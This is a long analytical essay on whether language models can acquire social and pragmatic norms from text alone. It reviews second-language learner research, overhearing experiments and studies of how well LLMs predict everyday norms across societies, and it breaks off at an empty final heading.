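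In *The Effects of Proficiency, Length of Residence, and Interaction on L2 Pragmatics*, Sagdic tested whether 30 students at an American institution could understand implied meaning in short recorded dialogues. Students did better if they had higher proficiency, had lived in the country longer or used English more, and proficiency was the strongest predictor. The ten students already enrolled in ordinary university courses scored about 7.5 points higher out of 24 than the 20 still in a language programme. The two groups probably differed in English, confidence and social life, so a sample this small can't separate these influences.

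In another study by Taguchi, learners who spent more time speaking or reading English made larger gains in how quickly they understood implicatures. The link with reading suggests that input alone may help, since nobody responds to a reader. But the result concerns only speed, and students who read more may also have studied more.

These studies also leave open whether contact teaches learners what to say or knowing what to say brings them more contact. Learners who already know what to say probably get more invitations and longer conversations. Bardovi-Harlig and Bastos wrote that "success in contact breeds greater success in contact". Taguchi and Li (2019), in *Replication research in contextual and individual influences in pragmatic competence*, argue that both Bardovi-Harlig and Bastos's study and the Beijing study need repeating. For now, the questionnaires support the claim that contact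 matters more than time abroad, but not the stronger claim that talking matters more than watching.

### Being corrected

Recorded conversations are better evidence on feedback because they show what a learner did before and after somebody reacted. In one study that Li describes, Belz and Kinginger had 11 American students of German exchange emails and online chat messages with 14 students in Germany for two months, so all the reactions were in writing. German has an informal "you", *du*, and a formal one, *Sie*, and students writing to each other would normally use *du*. The Germans did so from the start, but the Americans at first used *Sie* where it was out of place. Their partners pointed out the mistake to all of them without being asked, and most of the Americans then switched to *du*. Some changed abruptly, some gradually, and some continued to mix the two.

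The Americans had examples of the right form in front of them, but most adopted it only after somebody corrected them. Since every American received a correction, the study can't show how many would have changed anyway. It does show that learners can get useful feedback through text, without living abroad or meeting anyone in person, as long as someone writes back.

Feedback can also override what a learner has picked up by observation. Taguchi recounts a study by Diao of American students who shared dormitory rooms with Chinese students in Shanghai. One of the Americans, whom Diao calls Tuzi, often ended sentences with particles that add emotion. He had learned to do this during six months in southern China, where both men and women use them. In Shanghai they sound feminine, and his roommate told him to stop because they made him sound gay or like a woman. Tuzi objected that the difference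 was only regional, but his use of the particles fell by 9% over the semester. A female student, Ellen, used the same particles to imitate a cute feminine voice. Her roommate responded approvingly, and Ellen's use rose by 8%.

The roommate's remark was a sanction, a response that marks behaviour as unacceptable. Tuzi learned something about Shanghai from it that his earlier experience had not taught him. But a learner who relies on feedback learns the norms of whoever gives it. This feedback came from one young man, and others in the city may not have shared his views about how men should talk.

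Immersed learners get less correction than one might expect. Barron cites three studies that found little of it, and *The Role of Learner Variables in Pragmatic Development during Study Abroad* (2024), a review of 39 studies, reports that host families comment on learners' choices only occasionally, for example when a student asks. Hosts may also leave learners little room to practice. In a study by Pryde, hosts kept choosing the topics and who spoke, and students started no more topics at the end of their stay than at the beginning.

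Without open correction, learners have to work out norms from how people react. Li describes how two American students in Shanghai learned about Chinese compliments. One, who was white, learned mainly from the many compliments local people gave. The other, who came from a Chinese family, complimented local people and watched how they responded, read about the norms, and asked native speakers. The two students ended up with different ideas of what compliments are for.

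Learners can get correction and useful practice from non-native speakers, even those who speak the language imperfectly. Hassall found that learners abroad corrected each other and planned together how to handle situations. Taguchi describes a Chinese student in Japan whose interactional competence improved remarkably in one semester. Much of the improvement came from a discussion group where students from many countries spoke Japanese to each other.

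The effect of real consequences is much harder to isolate. When a roommate tells someone to stop talking in a certain way, the remark is both feedback and an unpleasant experience. Taguchi describes a game that comes closer to separating the two. Holden and Sykes designed it for learners of Spanish, who question characters to solve a murder mystery. Some characters prefer directness and others prefer hints, so a player who uses the wrong style doesn't get the clue. Players get practice and feedback without risking a friendship or a job. If they learned as much as students abroad, real consequences would seem unnecessary, but neither Taguchi nor Li reports such a comparison.

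The effect of talking to a variety of people is also hard to isolate. Barron cites a study of learners of French in which those who talked to people of various ages and backgrounds became more aware of colloquial phrases and forms of address. But they also talked more overall, so the benefit may have come from the amount of conversation.

The case studies therefore give reasonable, though small-scale, evidence that learners picked up things from feedback that they had not learned from observation. They don't show whether real consequences add anything to feedback, or whether variety matters apart from the amount of contact.

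### What lessons add

The Americans who kept writing *Sie* fit a well-known idea in language learning, the noticing hypothesis. Richard Schmidt, the linguist who observed Wes, argued that learners must consciously notice a form in what they hear or read before they can learn it. Wyner similarly concludes that input is not enough to teach pragmatics unless learners notice how people use particular forms. If so, feedback may help partly by drawing attention to something the learner had overlooked, which a teacher could also do.

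An experiment by House, which DeBoer summarises, supports this. House taught a 14-week communication course to two groups of advanced German learners of English, but only one group received explicit teaching and feedback on pragmatics. Both groups became more fluent at managing conversations, but the group that received it ended up better at opening and closing them, introducing topics and softening what they said. Because both groups took a communication course, the difference suggests that explicit teaching and feedback add something to practice. The study does not show which of the two helped more.

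Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also find that teaching pragmatics generally works (Jeon and Kaya 2006; Plonsky and Zhuang 2019). Their average effects need careful reading, because gains look larger when measured against learners' own earlier scores than against an untaught group. Sagdic also quotes Jeon and Kaya's suggestion that learners need a certain command of a language before they can acquire its pragmatics, a condition that current models easily meet.

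The effects of teaching do not always last. Alcón-Soler compared students abroad who were taught how to soften requests in emails with students abroad who were not. The taught students softened their requests more than the others right after the lessons, but not later in their stay. In a related study, the taught students also knew more after the lessons, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. Barron suggests that the students adjusted what they had been taught after comparing it with what they noticed around them. According to the 2024 review, students can also acquire the same knowledge through plenty of exposure and communication. Lessons may therefore get learners to the same point sooner.

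Teaching can only help with what teachers cover. Taguchi reviewed 58 studies of pragmatics teaching and found only one that dealt with small talk, although foreign employees see small talk as critical at work. Barron notes that language classes usually teach one standard variety, such as British or American English, and barely cover how pragmatic habits differ between regions. Textbooks can also give misleading advice, as Shimizu's study of compliments showed.

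The comparison with models is complicated because classroom learners may struggle not only from having nobody to respond to them, but also because their lessons contain too little of the language or the wrong parts of it. A model's training text is far more varied than any course and includes much informal conversation, so there is little reason to expect a model to repeat mistakes that come from poor input. There is more reason to worry about mistakes that learners needed correction to fix even though they had good examples, as with *du* and *Sie*. Even then, it is unclear whether the noticing hypothesis applies to models, since pretraining adjusts a model whenever it predicts a word badly and does not depend on conscious attention.

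Learners can also add conversation to classroom study without going abroad. *The benefits of social interaction and proficiency for foreign language acquisition* reports that 32 learners of Spanish in their home country were helped to learn its conventional expressions by using the language socially outside class. This agrees with the German email exchange, in which the Americans also stayed at home.

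### Learners who know a norm and reject it

Even with good input and plenty of contact, people learn different amounts. Barron reviewed 49 studies of students abroad and found that most students improve in some respects, while other habits stay the same or even move further from those of native speakers. Ren, for example, found that students abroad were hardly any better at softening refusals than a group that had stayed at home. The students abroad did better only in using one form of address and one softening expression.

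Some of this inconsistency comes from how the studies were designed. Only 11 of the 49 studies had a control group, and only two tested comprehension. About three in five of the studies that followed learners over time had 20 participants or fewer. About half of the 49 were black-box studies, which can show that learners differed but not why.

Some learners also understand a norm and decide against it. Siegal studied a woman in Japan who was expected to speak humbly to a Japanese professor but chose not to, because she saw herself as a competent researcher. Barron's own Irish students, who spent a year in Germany, were used to repeating an offer out of politeness after somebody had turned it down. Germans do this less. The students repeated offers less often as the year went on, but still more often than Germans did, and some said they preferred the Irish way.

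Loyalty to another variety of the language can have the same effect. Davis found that Korean students in Australia resisted Australian phrases because they preferred North American English. In other cases, the learner misunderstands the norm. One man studying in Japan avoided the particle *ne* because he believed it was feminine, and so never learned to use it properly.

These cases affect what research on learners can predict about models. If part of the gap between learners and native speakers comes from learners' own choices, that part is not evidence that there is something text can't teach.

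## The view that text is enough

Most of the American students who wrote *Sie* to their German partners switched to *du* only after the partners corrected them. Anyone who reads about those students can learn the same lesson without writing to a German. A model in pretraining also learns by reading, and its training text contains an enormous number of reactions to other people's conduct. On the view that text is enough, those reactions can teach the model what immersed learners pick up from experience.

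### What people write down

People seldom write norms down as rules, but they write a great deal when somebody breaks one. Suppose a guest cancels an hour before dinner. The guest sends an apology, the host complains to a friend, and somebody asks a forum whether the host is right to be annoyed. Such complaints, advice, apologies, gossip and quarrels describe both the breach and the sanction, and often include arguments about whether the sanction was fair. A model's training text contains far more of them than anyone could experience, including accounts of refusals that ended a friendship, which few people would want to try themselves.

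Defenders of the view can use this to answer the case studies of feedback. Tuzi learned from his roommate's remark that his sentence particles sounded feminine in Shanghai, and a reader can learn the same thing from the remark in Diao's study. Feedback has the advantage of addressing the mistake the learner has just made, while a reader has to connect somebody else's mistake to their own situation. But the more cases the text contains, the more likely it is to include one similar to the reader's.

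A language model may not need a record of every behaviour to learn the norms about it. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) argues that a norm depends on how much moral concern a behaviour evokes, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive a society is to that type. The paper's simple model predicted 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours across 42 societies. If norms are that regular, a language model could infer poorly documented norms from well-documented ones, though the regularity may be weaker for everyday behaviour that nobody argues about.

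People may also work more like language models than they seem to. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" If so, learning to predict text is at least the right kind of training. They also hold that sanctions help support norms, so their theory doesn't imply that reading about sanctions is as good as receiving them.

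### Learning by overhearing

People learn a lot from conversations they take no part in. *Learning Words through Overhearing* (Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan, 2001) tested whether two-year-olds could learn a new word that nobody had said to them. The first experiment involved 24 children aged about two and a half. An adult hid four unfamiliar toys in buckets and named one of them in sentences such as "Let's find the toma." Half the children played the game with her, while the others sat to one side as she played it with another adult and ignored them.

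Every child heard the word nine times. The adult later put the four toys on a tray and asked for the toma. Both groups picked the right toy more often than chance, with no significant difference between them. When the adult asked for their favourite, the children showed no preference for the toma, so they had not simply chosen the toy they liked best. In further experiments, children who had just turned two also learned names for objects by overhearing, but the results for verbs were less clear.

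Gampe, Liebal and Tomasello (2012) extended this work to younger children in *Eighteen-month-olds learn novel words through overhearing*. A study by Sudha Arunachalam comes closer to reading. According to Boston University's *Study Finds Toddlers Can Learn Verbs Even in Non-Social Contexts*, two-year-olds who heard new verbs in sentences without seeing the speakers could still use sentence structure to work out something about the verbs' meaning.

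People can even learn things by overhearing that they can't learn from being spoken to. A child whose parents say "you" only when talking to the child could reasonably conclude that "you" is the child's name. Hearing the parents call each other "you" corrects this. Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which second-born children, who overhear more of these exchanges, used pronouns correctly more often than first-born children. Similarly, a new employee can learn how colleagues turn down the boss by overhearing them do it, but not from how they turn down the new employee.

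The experiments are a limited guide to models. With 12 children in each group, a modest disadvantage for overhearers could have gone unnoticed. The overhearers also got to handle the toys before the test, and all the children had spent two years among people who talked to them. Learning what a word refers to is easier than learning when it would be rude to say it. The experiments show that a learner doesn't need to be the person addressed, but they leave open whether a learner could do without interaction altogether.

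### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The best-known evidence about models comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study used 555 everyday situations, each combining one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the situations, on a scale from 0 to 9.

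The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating for each situation. They asked five times and averaged the answers. To measure accuracy they used the mean absolute error:

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − mᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the model's estimate for situation i, mᵢ is the average human rating, and n is the number of situations. The researchers also calculated each participant's error by replacing the model's estimates with that person's own ratings.

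GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, less than those of any of the 555 participants. Because participants could only give whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and two people then did better than GPT-4.5. The researchers repeated the test with three newer models in August 2025.

| Model | Mean absolute error | People outperformed | People outperformed after rounding |
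|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's for 91%. GPT-5 therefore tracked the differences between situations slightly better, even though its estimates were further from the average ratings.

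The models tended to err in the same direction. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low, but GPT-5 rated it too high. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies and underestimated how acceptable it is to mumble there. Across all 555 situations, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60.

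Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated reading in church as private reading during a service, while people thought of hymns and prayers. They take such errors as a sign that some social understanding may require experience, but acknowledge that this is speculative. The errors don't clearly count against learning from text. Plenty of books describe congregations reading prayers, so the information was probably available. To explain the error about kissing in cinemas, the researchers suggest that films and novels show too much of the romance and too little of the annoyance it causes other people. If so, a better selection of text could correct the error.

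They also conclude that learning from language alone can produce this level of accuracy. But they tested finished assistants, which preference training had probably shaped too, so some of the accuracy may come from people's reactions to model replies.

### Comparing an average with individuals

A more serious problem is that the models predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own view. Somebody who knows the norm perfectly but likes singing will rate singing on a bus above the average, and the study counts this as an error.

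In an invented example, four people rate three situations from 0 to 9. Each knows exactly what the group thinks but has personal tastes that move every rating two points up or down. The predictor has no information about the situations and always answers 4.

| Situation | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Average | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing on a bus | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Eating in class | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
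| Whistling in a lift | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | 0.67 |

The predictor beats all four people, even though it gives singing and eating the same rating and the group minds singing more. Ana would have made no errors if somebody had asked her to predict the average. GPT-4.5 was clearly doing much more than this predictor, since a constant answer can't account for 89% of the variation. But the example shows that GPT-4.5 could predict the average better than every participant without having learned the norms better than they had. Averaging five of its answers also removed some of its random error, while each person rated a situation only once.

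Strimling and colleagues anticipate the objection. They argue that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly describing a standard they believe they share with others, rather than reporting a preference. On this account, each rating is an estimate of the same consensus the model was estimating. They cite research showing that people try to infer others' attitudes when making social judgements. They also say that future studies should give people and models the same prediction task.

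The defence is reasonable, because participants were asked how appropriate the behaviour was, not whether they would enjoy it. But it holds only to the extent that they kept their tastes out of their answers, which the study did not measure.

Research on related tasks suggests that models would still do well in a fairer contest. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* reports that models beat most laypeople and academic experts at predicting how answers to different questions on personality questionnaires go together. Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, reports that three chatbots were better than people at choosing the most effective response to difficult social situations. Neither result concerns the norms that Strimling and colleagues tested, so it is unknown how much of the models' lead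 on those norms would remain in a fairer contest.

### Writing both sides of a conversation

Rating situations requires sociopragmatic knowledge but not the ability to word a response. Chen, Li and Ye tested both in *A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis* (2024). They used 74 scenarios from earlier research on speech acts, including 20 requests and 13 refusals. In one scenario, "you" forgot to meet a classmate's friend who wanted to borrow notes, and the friend waited for an hour. Students at a British university wrote 82 short conversations based on the scenarios, and an early version of ChatGPT wrote 148.

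Of the five language features the researchers compared, only sentence structure differed clearly, with ChatGPT showing more variety. The students and ChatGPT used similarly varied vocabulary, linked their ideas in similar ways, and relied on much the same set phrases and strategies. Both refused mainly by giving reasons. ChatGPT expressed more gratitude and understanding, although 10 of its 17 expressions of gratitude came from four conversations. The students apologised more.

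The students also rated conversations other than their own. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how well the speakers understood the context, chose strategies, followed social norms, or judged politeness and directness. They rated ChatGPT's level of formality as more suitable, which Chen and colleagues partly attribute to young people's habit of writing short messages.

The students seem to have had some ability to tell ChatGPT's conversations from human ones, although Chen and colleagues say they could not. They judged 81% of the human conversations to be human, but only 50% of ChatGPT's. If they had been unable to tell, the two figures would have been about the same. The study was also fairly small, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two kinds of conversation were equally good.

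The result is still impressive for such an early model, and it supports the claim that text can teach pragmalinguistic knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about interactional competence. ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversation, so it decided how the other person reacted and never had to handle an unexpected reply, such as a colleague saying to bring the sister along. The prompts also stated how the speakers felt, for example that one was apologetic and the other annoyed, so ChatGPT did not have to work that out.

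### Norms in 90 societies

Americans write a great deal in English about how Americans behave. If models learn norms from text, they may do worse on societies that people write less about. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 situations, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

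Within a typical society, the models were good at distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87. But they were poor at distinguishing one society from another. The differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as the real ones, and for the average situation, their ranking of societies correlated with the survey's at only 0.23 to 0.33.

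These results are compatible because norms are broadly similar everywhere. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the survey found far more similarity than difference. A model can therefore do well in most places by applying the common pattern, without knowing much about any particular place. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their answers for the United States.

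The models' lead over individuals also shrank. On average across societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the survey averages than 82% of respondents did, and GPT-5.4 came closer than 46%. These shares varied widely by society, from almost no respondents to nearly all. As in the American comparison, respondents gave their own views, which weakens the result. The samples were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its accuracy.

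The errors fit the idea that models learn what people write about. The models were best at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting, and worst on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences more openly when some of them find the behaviour vulgar. Hardly anyone writes about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper, even if societies disagree about it.

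Prompting in the local language helped somewhat, but did not remove the problem. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The models also did poorly on differences between decades. When asked how ratings had changed since a survey about twenty years earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right for 65% of the situations, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. One reason may be that the training text mixes writing from different decades.

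### Reactions that nobody writes about

The view also assumes that text fairly represents how people react when somebody breaks a norm. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested whether six models could predict such reactions. They collected 450 breaches of everyday norms and asked 871 people how the person responsible and various onlookers would feel, and what the onlookers would do.

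People expected more restraint from those who were less close to the offender. Doing nothing made up 22% of their answers for family and close friends, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, although most shifted towards doing nothing for strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked what onlookers *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. People also expected family and close friends to feel some shame and guilt themselves, which the models mostly missed.

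One plausible explanation is that written accounts over-represent sanctions. A quarrel over a rude remark may produce messages, gossip and a long forum thread, while someone who lets the remark pass usually has nothing to write about. The study did not test this explanation, and preference training could also have made the models quicker to condemn. But if the explanation is right, text records many reactions to breaches and exaggerates how common those reactions are.

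People can also disagree about a norm, and averages can hide this. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested language models on situations in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, such as a guest who would rather not take their shoes off. The models, most of them small, could match the majority's choice but not how divided people were. The correlation between their uncertainty and people's was at most 0.24. Participants from five countries agreed with each other least when judging their own culture. Further training also changed how the models weighed norms against preferences. The assistant version of Llama gave more weight to preferences than its base version did, while the assistant version of Mistral gave more weight to norms. Knowing a norm from text therefore doesn't determine when a model will recommend following it.

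### What the view predicts

If text is enough, the remaining gaps should shrink as models improve and train on more text, even if nobody responds to them during training. The gaps should also be largest where people write little, as with newspapers, or selectively, as with reactions to rudeness. More text of the same kind would not close the gaps caused by selective writing, but better-chosen text might, such as diaries or transcripts that include occasions when nobody objected.

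The trend so far is unclear. GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5 on American norms, and GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5 at telling societies apart, though GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not. OpenAI released all three within about a year, and developers have since released stronger models. Even steady improvement would not show that more text was the cause, because newer models usually get more of every kind of training. A fair test would add text while keeping the later training stages the same.

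The view is easiest to challenge where no relevant text exists, as in experiments that present a model with a group that has invented norms. If the view is correct, what the model has learned about other groups should be enough for it to work out the new group's rules.

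## The view that conduct must be learned by taking part

Supporters of the opposing view argue that reading is never enough, because people learn how to behave by acting and seeing how others respond. They have four main arguments: knowing a rule is different from being able to act on it, much of social life is never written down, norms are local and change quickly, and people work out what they mean together as they talk. These arguments are independent, and some of them support learning by watching as much as learning by taking part.

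### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The new employee may know that a refusal should come with thanks, regret and an excuse, but not know what to say when the colleague suggests bringing the sister along. Taguchi therefore adds interactional competence to knowledge of wordings and norms. The other person's response can also change a speaker's aim, so someone who meant to refuse Friday's dinner may end up arranging a different evening.

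Language learners often know an expression but don't use it where a conversation calls for it. The advanced learners in Al-Gahtani and Roever's role plays surely knew the word "well", but none of them used it to open a refusal. If conduct must be learned by taking part, a high score on a test of norms doesn't show that somebody can follow those norms in conversation.

The argument is harder to apply to models. People fail partly because they run out of time while searching for words, which isn't a problem for a model. Pretraining also gives a model a great deal of practice at producing the next word, so it never learns rules without using them.

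Dialogue models rarely learn by taking part in conversations. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) points out that they learn to respond to conversations that other people produced. If the person in the transcript handled an awkward moment well, the conversation continues from that person's reply, whatever the model would have said. The model therefore never has to recover from a clumsy reply of its own.

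### What people leave unwritten

People rarely write down what they assume everyone can see and hear. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason language models need more than text. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. The paper's examples of this are mostly physical, but few people could say how long a pause has to be before a "yes" sounds reluctant.

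Sanctions are especially easy to leave out of written accounts. People often enforce norms through silence, avoidance, disapproving looks or exclusion, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that these signals often don't show which rule somebody broke. Online communities do the same when they remove or ignore a post without explanation. If the colleague never invites the newcomer again, the newcomer may not connect this with the refusal, and the colleague has little reason to write about it. A novelist would probably explain why the invitations stopped. Text therefore often gives readers the reason for a sanction, which newcomers have to work out for themselves.

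If this argument is sound, text lacks information that a learner needs, but recordings could supply much of it. Without taking part in a dinner party, a model could learn from videos that show the pauses, the glances and who gets left out. Bisk and colleagues themselves separate perception from taking part. Their five levels of experience are small text collections, the internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life.

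Bisk and colleagues base their case for the social level on the effects words have on people. A toddler can learn from others that "lame" means something bad, but learns the word's effect by calling somebody lame. "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to one person and hurt another who once struggled at school. They conclude that a model must take part in activities such as negotiating or comforting people to learn the effects of its words.

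Recordings show how other people react to insults. But speakers mostly say things they expect to go well, so an observer sees few of the other things they could have said. A participant can try a different remark and compare the reactions. This is an advantage of taking part, although written accounts of social disasters provide some of the same information.

Bisk and colleagues also thought training on text seemed to be reaching diminishing returns. Models have improved enormously since then, so this was too pessimistic, but their point about the effects of words doesn't depend on that view.

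### Norms as what a group enforces

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who worked on *Reading the Room*, developed a theory of norms, partly with Barry Weingast, in which sanctions are central. In this theory, a group classifies behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and sanctions members who behave unacceptably. Norms are equilibria, meaning patterns that last because members expect each other to follow them and to react when somebody doesn't.

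Almost any rule can therefore become a norm if a group enforces it. Wynn and colleagues give dress codes and greeting rituals as examples of "silly rules", which groups enforce vigorously even though they don't directly affect anyone's welfare. Nobody could derive such a rule from general moral principles. Eriksson and Strimling's model, which predicts norms from moral concerns, may therefore work well for contentious behaviour but poorly for an office's rules about greetings.

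Watching what people do isn't enough to identify a norm. Suppose everybody in two offices brings cake on their birthday. In one, it is only a habit, while in the other, people who forget get cold looks. A newcomer can tell the offices apart only by finding out what happens to somebody who brings no cake.

Norms can also change within a single episode of repeated interaction, and groups rarely state them in full. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model can't keep up with these norms by relying on knowledge from pretraining. A newcomer needs normative competence, the ability to infer from a group's behaviour and sanctions what it permits, and to act on it.

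This is a good argument against relying on a stored list of norms, however accurate, but a weaker one against learning from text, because a reader might learn how to work out unfamiliar rules. Many stories follow newcomers who notice who gets ignored and what that person has just done. Taking part in one group also doesn't teach someone the rules of the next. For example, Tuzi learned to use sentence particles in southern China, but his roommate in Shanghai then told him to stop.

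### Settling what words mean

The fourth argument starts from how people check that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe a conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?" and says no only after he replies "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan has not managed to ask his question until Barbara understands it.

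Psychologists call this process grounding. People look for evidence that they understand each other, and so build up common ground, the knowledge they can treat as shared. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006) describes two ways of inviting such evidence that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) identified. Speakers may describe something in a rising tone, as if asking whether the description is good enough, or give information in instalments and pause between them for the listener to respond.

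Common ground makes later conversation shorter and harder for outsiders to follow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, published conversations recorded in 2001 between ten pairs of students. One student described pictures of dogs or baskets so that the other could put matching cards in the same order. Each pair did this for four rounds with each set and made no mistakes. By the second round they used about half as many words as in the first, and by the third and fourth they had usually agreed on short labels.

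A transcript shows those labels and the questions that led to them, but not what each person had understood. Madureira and Schlangen illustrate the problem with a game in which one player describes a scene and another rebuilds it from clip art. They chose 90 moments from recorded games, and at half of these the original player had asked for clarification. Three other people read each game up to the chosen moment and decided whether they would ask.

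Individual readers asked questions at between 36% and 85% of the moments. Their agreement was low, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and including the original player's decisions reduced it to 0.06. This was a small pilot study, and the readers' disagreement suggests that personal habits matter too. Still, a model that imitates recorded questions may learn when other people were confused, rather than when it needs to ask.

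### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), go further and argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning at all. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes people use them for:

M ⊆ E × I

Understanding means getting from an expression to the communicative intent it conveys. A model in pretraining sees only expressions, so on this argument it has no way to learn which intents they can convey.

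Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

A then describes a coconut catapult she has invented. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in response to similar messages. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

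Bender and Koller's most important concession about social conduct is that the octopus in their thought experiment could probably manage everyday chat. They reason that such messages are mainly social, so a reply only has to be coherent. But small talk and refusals require more than coherence, since a coherent refusal can still hurt a colleague's feelings.

Bender and Koller add that A accepts the octopus's replies because she thinks they come from B and works to make sense of them. People who rate a chatbot's replies may interpret them as generously.

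Bender and Koller deny that more text would help, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise an infinite number of replies. That argument holds only if the octopus can't generalise well enough to handle new messages. Current chatbots regularly give useful answers to requests that nobody has made before, so the octopus story is a poor guide to what they can do.

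The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, so that success doesn't strictly refute it. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data goes beyond the form of language, and preference training arguably supplies such data. But the exemption also means the argument has little bearing on finished assistants.

They also concede that computer code often comes with tests pairing an input with the expected output, and that a learner able to interpret these tests could begin to learn what the code does. Forum threads may help a learner with social conduct in a similar way, because they pair a remark with somebody's reaction. The reaction is also only text, but this matters less for a dinner invitation than for a catapult, because much of what the newcomer has to deal with is the colleague's words.

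### Listeners who can't join in

In the best-known experiment on taking part in a conversation, by Schober and Clark in 1989, one person described abstract shapes so that a partner could arrange a set of cards. A third person heard every word and tried to arrange the same cards, but could not speak.

Wang and colleagues report that the partners placed the cards almost perfectly. The overhearers placed about 80% correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who began listening to the recordings in the third round did worst, at 68% to 73%. According to Catchpole, letting overhearers stop and start the tape as often as they liked didn't seem to help.

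Distraction doesn't explain the difference, because Schober and Clark's overhearers were trying to do the same task as the partners. But they couldn't ask questions, and the speaker moved on once the partner had understood, whether or not the overhearers had. By contrast, *Remembering conversation in group settings* had its overhearers play computer chess, because overhearers in everyday life are often busy with something else.

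Even so, those who listened from the start understood most of the descriptions and improved with more listening. Catchpole also describes a 1999 study by Fox Tree in which overhearers identified shapes more accurately after hearing a dialogue than after hearing one person give instructions. Catchpole's own experiments replicated this result, possibly because a partner often asks the questions an overhearer would have asked. If so, conversation transcripts may be particularly useful training text.

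Taking part can also make people overconfident. In the experiments in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers tried to convey a particular meaning with ambiguous sentences, and overestimated how often their listeners understood it. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not consistently make this mistake.

Schober and Clark's result doesn't apply directly to language models because it concerns how well adults follow one conversation, not how they learned to converse. The overhearers had spent their lives talking to people. A model is like an overhearer during pretraining, but once it is in use as a chatbot, people address it directly and it can ask them questions. The experiment doesn't show whether a learner who misses part of each conversation can still acquire the general skill from millions of them.

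Another experiment by Kuhl, Tsao and Liu in 2003 did test learning. After brief sessions with a live Mandarin speaker, infants growing up with English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds, but infants who got their Mandarin from recordings did not. Bender and Koller cite Kuhl's later work for this finding. They also cite an observation that Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it.

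They also cite a study by Baldwin, in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This seems to conflict with Akhtar's experiments, in which two-year-olds learned new words by overhearing, but those children were older and sat near the adults while they played. To learn a word, young children may need to know what the speaker is attending to, but may not need to be the person addressed.

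The infant experiment is an even less direct guide to models because it concerns speech sounds, which text doesn't contain. More importantly, models learn excellent grammar and vocabulary from text without a live partner, so they don't depend on one as infants do. A live speaker may help mainly by directing an infant's attention to the right sounds, and models don't need that help in pretraining.

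### Nine predictions

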